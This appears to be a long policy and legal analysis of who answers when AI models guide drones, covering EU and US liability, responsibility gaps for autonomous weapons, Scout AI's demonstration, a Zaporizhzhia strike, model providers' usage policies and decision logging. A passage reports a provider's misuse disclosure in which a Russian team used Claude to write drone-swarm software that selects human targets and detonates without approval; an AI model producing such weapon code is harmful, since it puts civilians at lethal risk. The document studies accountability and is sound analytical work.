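The integrator is the most exposed to liability of the three firms. It sold the complete system under its own name, which makes it a manufacturer, and it connected the model itself. A manufacturer is liable for defective components it integrates, so the man can claim from the integrator without proving whether the fault lay in its prompt or in the rented model.

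The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops or produces a product for their own use. An inspection company that buys a drone, connects a model and writes the prompts in-house could therefore be strictly liable both as the aircraft's holder and as its manufacturer.

The integrator might try several defences:

- It could blame the remote pilot for approving the landing. Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission does not reduce what a manufacturer owes for a defective product. The recitals also treat a machine user's lapse of concentration as foreseeable. A manufacturer that expects a tired pilot to catch every mistake may have designed an unsafe system.
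- It could argue that the defect arrived with the model update, after the sale. Manufacturers can normally escape liability for later defects, but Article 11 removes this defence for software updates within their control. Control includes consenting to another firm's updates. An integrator that connects its drones to a model labelled "latest" has arguably consented in advance.
- It could claim that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This seems unlikely to succeed, since researchers had published evidence of hallucinations in aerial captions by 2025. In Finland the defence isn't available at all, according to Reed Smith, while Germany keeps it for most products.
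- It could argue that the drone was safe enough, because a careful person looking at the same image would also have missed the man.

The last argument seems strongest, but a human pilot who noticed a sheet on the ground might have chosen another site even without suspecting that someone was under it.

### When a model provider counts as a component maker

A component can be software or a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. The Directive's example is a voice assistant that controls other products. A cloud-hosted model that chooses landing sites is both software and a related service. If the integrator connects such a model to a drone, the model's maker is liable alongside the integrator, provided that the model was defective and made the drone defective. The Directive does not require the maker to have known about the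 drone.

It is harder to decide whether the model itself was defective. People use a general-purpose model to write emails, summarise documents and describe pictures, and they know that it makes mistakes. Its provider would argue that nobody is entitled to expect it to detect a person under a sheet from the air. The man's case would be stronger if the provider advertised the model for robots or drones, or if the update made it much worse at recognising covered objects.

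The provider could also rely on a defence reserved for component makers, who escape liability if they prove that the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to its manufacturer's instructions. Suppose the model answers "possibly a tarpaulin" when allowed to write freely, but the integrator's format permits only "clear" or "blocked". The provider could then attribute the defect to the format. If the model instead writes "bare ground" when it can answer freely, that defence becomes much weaker.

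A provider might argue that its model supplied information rather than a product. The Directive doesn't treat the content of digital files as a product, and in *Krone* (2021) the EU's highest court held that a newspaper containing inaccurate health advice was not a defective product under the 1985 law. The argument is reasonable when a chatbot gives written advice to a person. It seems weaker when software passes the model's label straight to a planner, because the harm then results from running a program that helps control a machine.

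Liability is harder to assign when a drone uses an open-weight model, because EU product liability law excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An integrator that builds such a model into a drone it sells is liable for the model's defects, but the model's developers are not. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a company publishes its weights free of charge to attract paying customers, or under a licence that restricts their use.

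Proving any of this against a provider requires evidence that only the provider may have. If the man sues the provider in Germany, the court can order it to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. If he sues only the integrator, the court can still order the provider to disclose evidence as a third party. Germany's parliament added this power late in the process, according to A&O Shearman. But a third party can refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and the court can't presume a defect because a third party fails to disclose evidence.

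### What contracts can and cannot shift

Standard terms for cloud software often limit the provider's liability to the fees the customer recently paid, and may forbid safety-critical uses. The man never agreed to those terms, and Article 15 prevents any contract from limiting or excluding what a manufacturer owes him under the Directive.

A provider's ban on using its model to fly drones could still affect liability indirectly, since courts consider how a provider presents its product and how people will foreseeably use it. But foreseeable use can include misuse, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The ban would help the provider more if it enforced the ban than if it knowingly sold access to drone companies.

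Contracts have much more effect on how firms divide the cost among themselves. When several firms are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them, which can then seek a contribution from the others. Suppose the man's loss is €300,000 and a court considers the integrator and the provider equally responsible. If the integrator pays him, it would normally seek €150,000 from the provider. If a valid contract term caps the provider's liability at the €4,000 the integrator paid in fees last year, the integrator bears €296,000.

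The Directive expressly allows an integrator to waive its claim against a software maker only if that maker was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the component on the market. National contract law determines whether a large provider can rely on a similar waiver or a low liability cap, and this could decide who finally pays in many cases.

The operator's insurer may also be able to claim against the manufacturers. Article 5 lets someone who has taken over the injured person's rights bring the same claim, and this can include an insurer that has compensated that person. The dispute about the model may therefore be between an insurer and a software firm, long after the injured person has been paid.

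### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. It would also have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

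The withdrawal does little harm to the man in Germany, who has strict liability claims against the operator and the manufacturers. It matters more to people whose claims strict liability doesn't cover. A business that loses income when a drone cuts its power may have to prove negligence. Someone a drone films unlawfully cannot rely on the Product Liability Directive, because an invasion of privacy alone does not trigger liability under it. In both cases, national law determines whether the claimant gets help obtaining logs or proving that carelessness led to the model's output.

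The gap also affects claims against companies that use AI but did not make it. If the man's loss exceeded the strict liability cap, he might want to prove that the operator ignored earlier warnings about bad landing sites. The Product Liability Directive's presumptions would not help him, because they concern defective products, not careless use. Critics of the withdrawn proposal argued that national courts could manage such cases under existing rules. They may be right about an ordinary failure to maintain a drone, but a claim that the operator relied too much on a model's labels could be harder.

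### The United States

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates most commercial drone flights under Part 107, a set of rules from 2016 that makes the remote pilot in command directly responsible for the flight and forbids careless or reckless operation. A pilot or a network of observers must keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants an individual waiver, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. Part 107 does not require liability insurance.

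In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* lists deliveries, farming and aerial surveying among the intended uses. The FAA would authorise organisations, each of which would name an operations supervisor with overall responsibility. Flight coordinators would monitor the aircraft. Neither role would require a pilot certificate. National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* describes this as a move from a pilot-centred model to one in which the organisation is responsible for safety management, maintenance and oversight.

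Part 108 is not yet in force, and the final text may differ from the proposal. The FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026, when its contents were not public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still under review on 3 December, four days before the deadline set by Congress (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

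Even after it takes effect, Part 108 will mainly determine whom the FAA can hold responsible for complying with its rules. State law will usually determine who compensates an injured person. In a negligence claim, the man would have to prove that a defendant owed him a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused his injury. Evidence that the defendant broke an FAA rule can help prove the failure. If the pilot was an employee acting in the course of the job, the company is normally liable for the pilot's negligence too.

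Courts sometimes let a jury infer negligence from the accident itself, when such accidents rarely happen without negligence and the defendant controlled what caused the harm. If a drone lands on a person, the operator could contest this inference by arguing that the pilot, the integrator and the model provider each controlled only part of the decision.

The rules for product claims vary between states. In many, the man would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, such as a laser sensor under the drone or a menu option to hover and ask the pilot. A model provider would have a better defence than in Europe, because the widely cited *Restatement (Third) of Torts* generally protects the supplier of a sound component unless it took a substantial part in designing the finished product. Renting out access to a model would probably not count as taking a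 substantial part, but helping the integrator tune it for landings might.

The law is also unclear on whether a language model is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a chatbot app proceed in May 2025, but only where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the app was defective. It would probably be easier to argue that a drone's language model is a product, since the model would be part of a physical machine.

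One clear advantage for American claimants is that they can usually demand documents from defendants and other companies before trial, without waiting for a special rule about AI.

### Does the blame land on the remote pilot?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control. Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this pattern, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

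A driving case shows how this can happen. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

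The case only partly fits Elish's argument, because Vasquez failed in a clear duty to watch the road. A drone pilot who checks the screen carefully but receives a misleading label is a better example of a crumple zone.

Drone pilots can face punishment. In 2017, a Seattle court sentenced a pilot to 30 days in jail after his drone knocked a woman unconscious at a parade. Investigators sometimes look beyond the pilot. In 2019, a 95 kg drone went out of control at Goodwood in England, failed to respond to its emergency cut-off and crashed about 40 metres from occupied houses. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch criticised the aircraft's design and construction, the operator's safety documents and the regulator's oversight.

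The usual reply to Elish is that operator liability avoids the problem. If the company pays whether or not its pilot was careless, the injured person doesn't need to blame the pilot, and the company has a reason to buy a better system. This reply is largely convincing for compensation in Germany or Britain. A third party's mistake does not reduce a manufacturer's liability, which also protects the pilot. Part 108's focus on the organisation would do the same if the final rule keeps it.

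Strict liability does not stop a prosecutor from charging the pilot or an employer from dismissing them. An operator might prefer to blame its pilot, because admitting that its landing procedure was unsafe could ground its whole fleet.

Operator liability can also make a small company pay for a mistake it may not have been able to detect or correct. This happens when contract terms prevent the operator or integrator from recovering the money from a much larger model provider.

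American juries can divide responsibility between a human operator and a manufacturer. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found a driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash. The driver had looked away from the road while using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. The verdict shows that a human's carelessness does not necessarily free the manufacturer from liability, although the case involved neither a drone nor a language model.

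In the tarpaulin case, a fair division of responsibility would depend on what each party could have changed. The pilot could have rejected one landing, but the integrator could have added a second sensor or a better screen to every drone it sold. If the pilot had only ten seconds and the words "clear ground" to go on, most of the responsibility should probably fall on the companies that decided this was enough for an approval.

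## Who answers for an armed drone that chooses its own target?

Soldiers may lawfully kill enemy fighters, and an attack that also kills civilians is not always a crime. Strict liability and compulsory insurance do not normally cover attacks in an armed conflict. Finding the person who decided to attack therefore matters much more for accountability in wartime than in peacetime, and that person is harder to find when software selects the target. Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap.

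### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), a paper about machines that learn. His argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually could. The manufacturer answers when the machine departs from its specification, and the user answers for using it badly.
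3. A learning machine changes its own rules after it leaves the factory, so neither the manufacturer nor the user can fully predict or control it.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody meets the condition in step 1.

Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, an option he considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas cannot close.

Step 3 only partly applies to language models. A model's weights normally stay fixed during a flight, so engineers can test the exact version that will fly. But they cannot tell from the weights how the model will respond to an unfamiliar image, and no test covers every battlefield. The people who deploy the model can therefore know roughly how often it makes mistakes, but not which mistakes it will make.

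In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons. His premise is that a war is fought justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* finds the same premise in the Lieber Code, the rules of land warfare that Abraham Lincoln commissioned in the 1860s. There is also a practical reason to accept the premise, since accountability has long deterred people from causing harm, as *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) points out.

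Sparrow then considers who could answer for a death. As an invented example, suppose an officer sends an armed drone to destroy military trucks along a road. Its model labels a farmer's covered truck as a rocket launcher, and the drone attacks it and kills the farmer. Sparrow's reasoning would rule out each candidate:

- The designers may have warned the army that the drone sometimes misidentifies vehicles, in which case the army accepted that risk. An autonomous weapon also makes choices that its designers did not determine. Sparrow compares designers with parents, who are not to blame for what their children do as independent adults.
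- The officer ordered the drone to look for trucks but did not choose this one. The more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer for the choice.
- The drone cannot suffer, so nobody can meaningfully punish it.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, but he had in mind machines much more independent than a drone that matches pictures to a list of target types. That kind of drone is closer to a missile with an unreliable sensor, and people have long been held accountable for missile strikes.

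### Who could fill the gap

The most direct reply is that whoever deploys the weapon is responsible. Artillery officers can't predict exactly where each shell will land, but they still answer for firing into a village. Sparrow considers this comparison unfair once the weapon chooses its own targets. But the officer who deploys such a weapon still chooses the area, the time and the type of target, and can learn how often it makes mistakes.

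Suppose tests show that one in 50 of the vehicles the drone attacks is civilian. An officer who orders 200 attacks should expect about four on civilian vehicles and can't claim to be surprised by one. If an untested update has raised the true rate to one in ten, some of the blame shifts from the officer to the people who released the update.

This holds the officer responsible for taking a risk, not for choosing to kill the farmer. That seems enough for many purposes, since people blame a drunk driver who never chose a victim. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, objects that existing law relies too heavily on individual intent. When an enemy jams a drone's link, nobody may be able to check what it detected or attacked, even afterwards. The objection is strong where an investigator must reconstruct a particular strike, but weaker for the decision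 to launch, because people made that decision before the link failed and probably left orders and plans behind.

Others, including Marcus Schulzke in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), would divide responsibility among everyone who shaped the decision. In the farmer's case, the officer might answer for choosing a road with farm traffic, the army's technical staff for approving the update, and the integrator for giving the model no way to report uncertainty. Dividing responsibility reflects how such decisions are made, but it could leave each person with too little responsibility to matter.

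The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) cites a study by Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, that describes this danger. Boulanin gives four reasons why accountability is difficult: many people are involved, from coders to commanders; the law is unsettled; the software is unpredictable; and when commanders commit to using a system, it is hard for them to foresee what it will do. Dividing responsibility would probably work only if each person had a specific duty before the strike.

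Firms may also avoid their share of liability. The US Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) generally protects a military contractor from design-defect claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. An integrator that delivered the drone the army had specified could therefore have a better defence than the integrator in the civil tarpaulin case.

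Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller challenge Sparrow's first premise. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), they argue that a weapon should be judged mainly by whether it distributes risk fairly, not by whether someone is to blame for every death. If autonomous drones put civilians at less risk than soldiers would, it seems odd to accept more deaths just so that someone can answer for each one. But this argument depends on good evidence that the drones are safer, which armies can't easily provide if they publish little about their mistakes.

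The state that sends the drone can also answer for it. Under the law of armed conflict, a state is responsible for what members of its armed forces do and must compensate for breaches. Nobody has to identify a guilty soldier or explain the model's choice, so state responsibility is the most complete legal answer to the accountability gap.

A state's responsibility for a drone strike is hard to enforce because a victim's family usually cannot sue a foreign state over its armed forces' conduct in a war. The state also owes nothing for a mistake that broke no rule. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) proposes holding states accountable for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. This would help families get compensation but would not settle whether anyone deserves blame.

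### What the law asks of commanders and states

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to others. Attackers' main duties, as summarised by the Turkish news channel Anews, are to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them. They must also cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian.

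A commander cannot cancel an attack by a drone that has no radio link. The commander must then take most precautions before launch, for example by limiting the drone to a small area, a short time, and target types that civilians don't own, such as tanks rather than trucks. If the commander can't limit the weapon enough, the lawful choice may be not to launch it.

Commanders are criminally responsible for unlawful attacks they order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, they can also be criminally responsible for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A drone is not a subordinate in this sense and cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine applies only when a person under the commander's authority used the drone criminally.

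Intent is the main obstacle to a prosecution. Article 30 of the International Criminal Court's statute normally requires intent and knowledge. Castellanos-Jankiewicz concludes that a commander is unlikely to face prosecution if a drone unforeseeably kills someone while nobody can observe it. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a lower standard when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić in 2003, treating recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Under that standard, ignoring a known and serious error rate could be criminal.

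Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires the protocol's parties to determine, before they use a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party but conducts legal reviews as a matter of policy. According to the Lieber Institute article, a reviewer should be able to say, before the system flies, where human judgement enters each mode of operation.

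An Article 36 review could prevent many problems, but each state reviews its own weapons and rarely publishes the results. Article 36 also doesn't specify whether a new version of a language model counts as a new weapon, though an update that changes which vehicles the model labels as military could affect civilians more than a new airframe would.

### US Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The updated directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected.

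The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and weapon users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Commanders and users must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

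Depending on how "appropriate" is interpreted, a commander who chooses the area, time and type of target may have exercised enough judgement under the directive without seeing the vehicle that the drone attacks. Allies use similarly flexible terms. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes British policy as requiring "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for clear human responsibility. Such terms can cover many different weapons, but they give an investigator no fixed standard for judging a commander.

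The rules described here are those of 2023, and the directive may have changed since. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* discussed it, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued it.

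Critics disagree about what a new text should do. In a letter to defence secretary Pete Hegseth, US senator Gallego (2026) warned against speeding up fielding, shortening tests or restricting human judgement. Just Security points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous because of how soldiers must use them under military doctrine. CSIS wants to treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon itself. On that view, a language model that selects targets would need a weapons review even if it ran in a command post rather than on the drone.

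Other Pentagon policies point towards more autonomy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, covers an unpublished targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. The doctrine describes a future shift from people starting actions to AI starting them while people monitor. It also notes "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines without providing them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Both accounts can be accurate, because the doctrine chapter concerns the future and the official described current practice.

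The Pentagon is also preparing a command for such weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials set deadlines for the command two months after Hegseth proposed it.

### Scout AI's truck demonstration

Scout AI, a California company founded in 2024, has demonstrated a language-model system directing an armed drone. Jacobs describes the demonstration in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, drawing on a report in *Wired*. Someone entered a command into the company's software, Fury Orchestrator. A model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and several drones. Those models sent commands to the vehicles' own driving and flight software. The ground vehicle drove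 to a waypoint and released the drones, and one of them destroyed an unarmed truck with an explosive charge. The software carried out the strike without human intervention in real time.

The company's own release, Scout AI (2026), puts more emphasis on the role of people. It says that Fury submits its plan to the commander for approval before starting, and that a person supervises the mission. It also says that Fury changes the plan as the situation develops and, once a drone identifies the target, redirects the other machines and arranges the next steps by itself.

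The two accounts probably describe the same demonstration, and they are compatible if so, because a person can approve a plan at the start, watch the mission, and take no part in the decision to detonate. The commander's approval then covers only the original plan, but the strike follows from a later version and from instructions that one model sends to another. If the large model wrote "the truck by the trees" and a drone's model picked a different truck, the approved plan would still look correct.

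The demonstration caused no responsibility gap, because it took place on a test site and nobody died. In a real mission, responsibility would depend on the commander's order. If the commander identified one particular truck, they would have selected the target, and the directive would probably treat the weapon as semi-autonomous. If the order were to find and destroy enemy vehicles in an area, the model would have to decide which vehicles were hostile. The same software could therefore fall under different rules on different missions.

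Scout AI would also be harder to excuse than the designers in Sparrow's argument. OODA Loop's *Colby Adcock's Scout AI raises $100M to train its models for war* reports that the company builds on existing language models and trains them further for military work. Scout AI therefore chooses the base model, the additional training and the limits on what the system may do. The company says its software follows rules of engagement and international law. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told *Wired* that the United States needs to use AI in defence to stay competitive, but that verifying that such models behave reliably is difficult. Scout AI expected the system to need at least another year of development before it was ready to deploy.

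### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48, all civilians, at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. *The New York Times* reported on 24 August that software, not a person, had selected the object to attack. According to Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), someone programs this kind of drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and as it approaches, the drone picks a final target, like propane tanks, from the types of object it has learned to recognise.

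The evidence comes from Ukrainian experts and officials who examined the wreckage. The drones had cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for communicating with a pilot. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals. Officials said the computer in the drone that struck was unencrypted, so experts could view its stored terrain images and the code listing its target types.

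This is fairly good evidence that no remote pilot chose the final target. But it comes from one side in the war, and the newspaper's photographs show other drones from the same campaign, not the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians. Public reports do not show that the drone used a language model. Terrain matching and a fixed list of target types suggest more conventional image recognition, which runs more easily on a small on-board computer. The case is relevant because it raises the same question of responsibility, but it does not show how language models behave in combat.

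The software may not have selected people as its target. Digital Trends reports that the drone failed to reach its target, probably the tanks, and exploded nearby. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that it failed to clear a building and came down near sheltering civilians. He asks who intended the deaths, since the people who programmed the drone had chosen a category of target rather than a specific victim.

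The gap seems narrower than his question implies. If the reports are right, people chose to attack a petrol station in a city. Petrol stations are normally civilian objects, although one that supplies an army can become a lawful target. If this one was civilian, sending the drone there was unlawful, whichever tank the software selected. If it was a lawful target, the attackers still had to consider who might be nearby. Civilians are usually present at a petrol station, and nobody could call off the drone's attack.

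A prosecutor might therefore find it easier to prove an intentional attack on a civilian object than an intention to kill these three people. Identifying who programmed the drone and who approved its use would be harder. State responsibility avoids that problem. The Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023, records claims for harm caused by Russia's invasion but does not pay them. Families do not have to name a soldier to make a claim.

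The gap would be wider if the same drone had flown over the city looking for any vehicle that resembled a military truck, because no human decision would have been tied to a particular place. Ukraine has also tested systems that select their own targets. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes an incident near Bakhmut two years ago in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. A Ukrainian drone maker said his side expected everything in the selected area to die. A commander who knows this before launch would struggle to argue that a civilian death there was unforeseeable.

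### How a swarm reaches a decision

When several drones act together, their designers must decide how to combine what the drones detect. The Lieber Institute article describes three patterns that it finds in the war in Ukraine:

| Pattern | How the group acts | Where to look for the decision | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every drone must be satisfied | The group attacks only when each member meets its own threshold for a target | In the confirmation for each drone | The confirmations must come from people |
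| Enough drones must succeed | The operation accepts losses and succeeds if enough drones reach their targets | Across the whole group and the people who designed it | No single drone's record shows whether the operation was lawful |
| One drone leads | A leader coordinates and the others follow | With whoever set the leader's parameters | If an enemy deceives the leader, every follower makes the same mistake |

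According to the article, accountability is easiest to trace in the first pattern because people explicitly confirmed the targets and left a record. The rule that every drone must agree does not ensure human confirmation, because five drones can agree on a target without any human decision if software triggers each confirmation.

The choice of rule also affects how often the group makes mistakes. Suppose five drones examine a farmer's truck, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly labelling it as military. If one leader decides, the chance of an attack is 10%. If at least three of the five must agree, it falls to about 0.9%, and if all five must agree, to 0.001%. But these figures assume the drones make mistakes independently. Five copies of the same model looking at the same truck from similar angles will often make the same mistake, so the real chance could be much closer to 10% under all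 three rules.

Scout AI's design resembles the third pattern, with the large model as the leader. An investigator would know to start with that model, because all the orders come from it. But if it misinterprets the commander's instruction, the error reaches every vehicle.

The article concludes that the rule is a legal choice as well as an engineering one, and that an Article 36 review should cover it. This seems right, because the designers fix the rule before the flight, and a commander can't later cite a human decision that the system never required.

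Large groups of drones do not always work this way. Ukraine used roughly 100 drones to attack Russian airbases in June 2025, but each reportedly had its own pilot. Two specialists writing in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, have found no evidence of true swarming anywhere, though they do not count leader-and-follower teams as swarms. Their definition matters for judging military capability, but a group of drones needs a decision rule whether or not it counts as a swarm.

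### What model providers allow

Model providers can decide who uses their models and for what, and they can change these policies at short notice. OpenAI dropped a general ban on military use from its policy in January 2024 but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military uses, but the company made an exception for US national security agencies in November 2024. In February 2025, Google removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

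The Pentagon now wants suppliers to place fewer limits on how it uses their AI models. Hegseth told the department on 9 January 2026 to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Arms Control Today calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

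The Pentagon has a reasonable case, since an elected government is more accountable to the public than a company and can't plan around terms that a supplier may change. But allowing "any lawful use" leaves the most disputed cases open, because no law specifically bans fully autonomous weapons. The provider may also know better than its customer how often the model misreads an image or an order. A limit based on that knowledge is more like a safety warning than an attempt to make military policy.

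A ban works only if the provider can enforce it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, including its use to develop conventional weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* describes one of the cases. A small team in Russia used Claude to write software that let a group of drones select targets, including people, and order detonations without a person's approval. The team hid its location with commercial VPNs. It tested the software on real circuit boards, but it is unclear whether the team used it in flight. Anthropic judged that the developers were not a Russian state body and banned their accounts.

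The ban ended access to Claude but could not take back software Claude had already written. The provider of an open-weight model has even less control, because customers can keep running their own copies after the provider objects. In the Russian case, Claude helped write the weapon's software, so a language model can contribute to a strike without being on the drone or running during the attack.

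As with civil drones, a model provider's terms of use do not bind the people an armed drone harms. Still, a provider that allows weapons use may be easier to blame for a bad model than one whose customer broke a ban on it.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019, its members agreed on principles that include keeping humans responsible for decisions to use autonomous weapons. But the convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block new rules. At the 2021 review conference, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021).

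The next review conference ran from 16 November 2026 into the early hours of 21 November. Government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be binding. The conference gave them until the end of 2028 to develop the text and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate".

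The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, puts the number at around 100 and names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that these weapons are already in use and that delay will make them harder to restrict. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) makes a similar case and lists weaker accountability among the dangers. Governments that see no need for a treaty argue that existing humanitarian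 law is adequate. The Lieber Institute article partly supports this view, since it proposes applying existing law earlier, when armies design a weapon, rather than rewriting it.

A ban on unpredictable weapons would reduce the responsibility gap by preventing the hardest cases. It would also give prosecutors and courts a clearer rule, because using a banned weapon would be wrong whatever it hit. But the experts' text would not close the gap by itself. Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticises it for not dealing adequately with drones that lose contact after launch and for placing no responsibility on the companies that build them.

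The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" that keeps a binding treaty possible, Anews reports. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". If consensus fails again in 2028, supporters could turn to the General Assembly or start a separate process, as governments did for the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and Israel never joined that treaty and could stay out of a new one too.

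## What must be recorded so that a decision can be reconstructed?

Most drones already keep detailed flight logs. An investigator can usually establish from these where the aircraft went and which commands the autopilot carried out, but not how a language model arrived at a command. Reconstructing that step requires a decision log, a time-stamped record of the inputs, model version, outputs, approvals and commands behind each decision. Researchers have proposed several formats for such records since 2017, mostly for robots and software agents.

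### What drones already record

PX4 and ArduPilot write a flight log to a memory card on the aircraft. The log contains sensor readings, the estimated position and attitude, motor outputs, battery level, flight modes and received commands, some of which are recorded many times a second. Ground-control software often saves part of this data as it arrives by radio, so that part survives even if the drone is never found.

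In the tarpaulin case, an ArduPilot flight log would show whether the ground software ordered the landing or a low battery triggered it, because ArduPilot stores a reason code with each change of flight mode. Both autopilots can also log the MAVLink number of the program that sent a command, but that number would be the same whether a language model or a person had used the program to order the landing. The log would not contain the prompt, the model's version or the words "clear ground".

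Remote identification, a radio broadcast that works somewhat like a number plate, is even less useful for reconstructing a decision. American rules require most drones to broadcast, about once a second, an identifier, their position, altitude and speed, the time, and the location of the control station or take-off point. European rules are similar and include the operator's registration number. Police can use the broadcast to find the operator, but it doesn't show who or what chose a manoeuvre. It also leaves no record unless somebody nearby receives and saves it.

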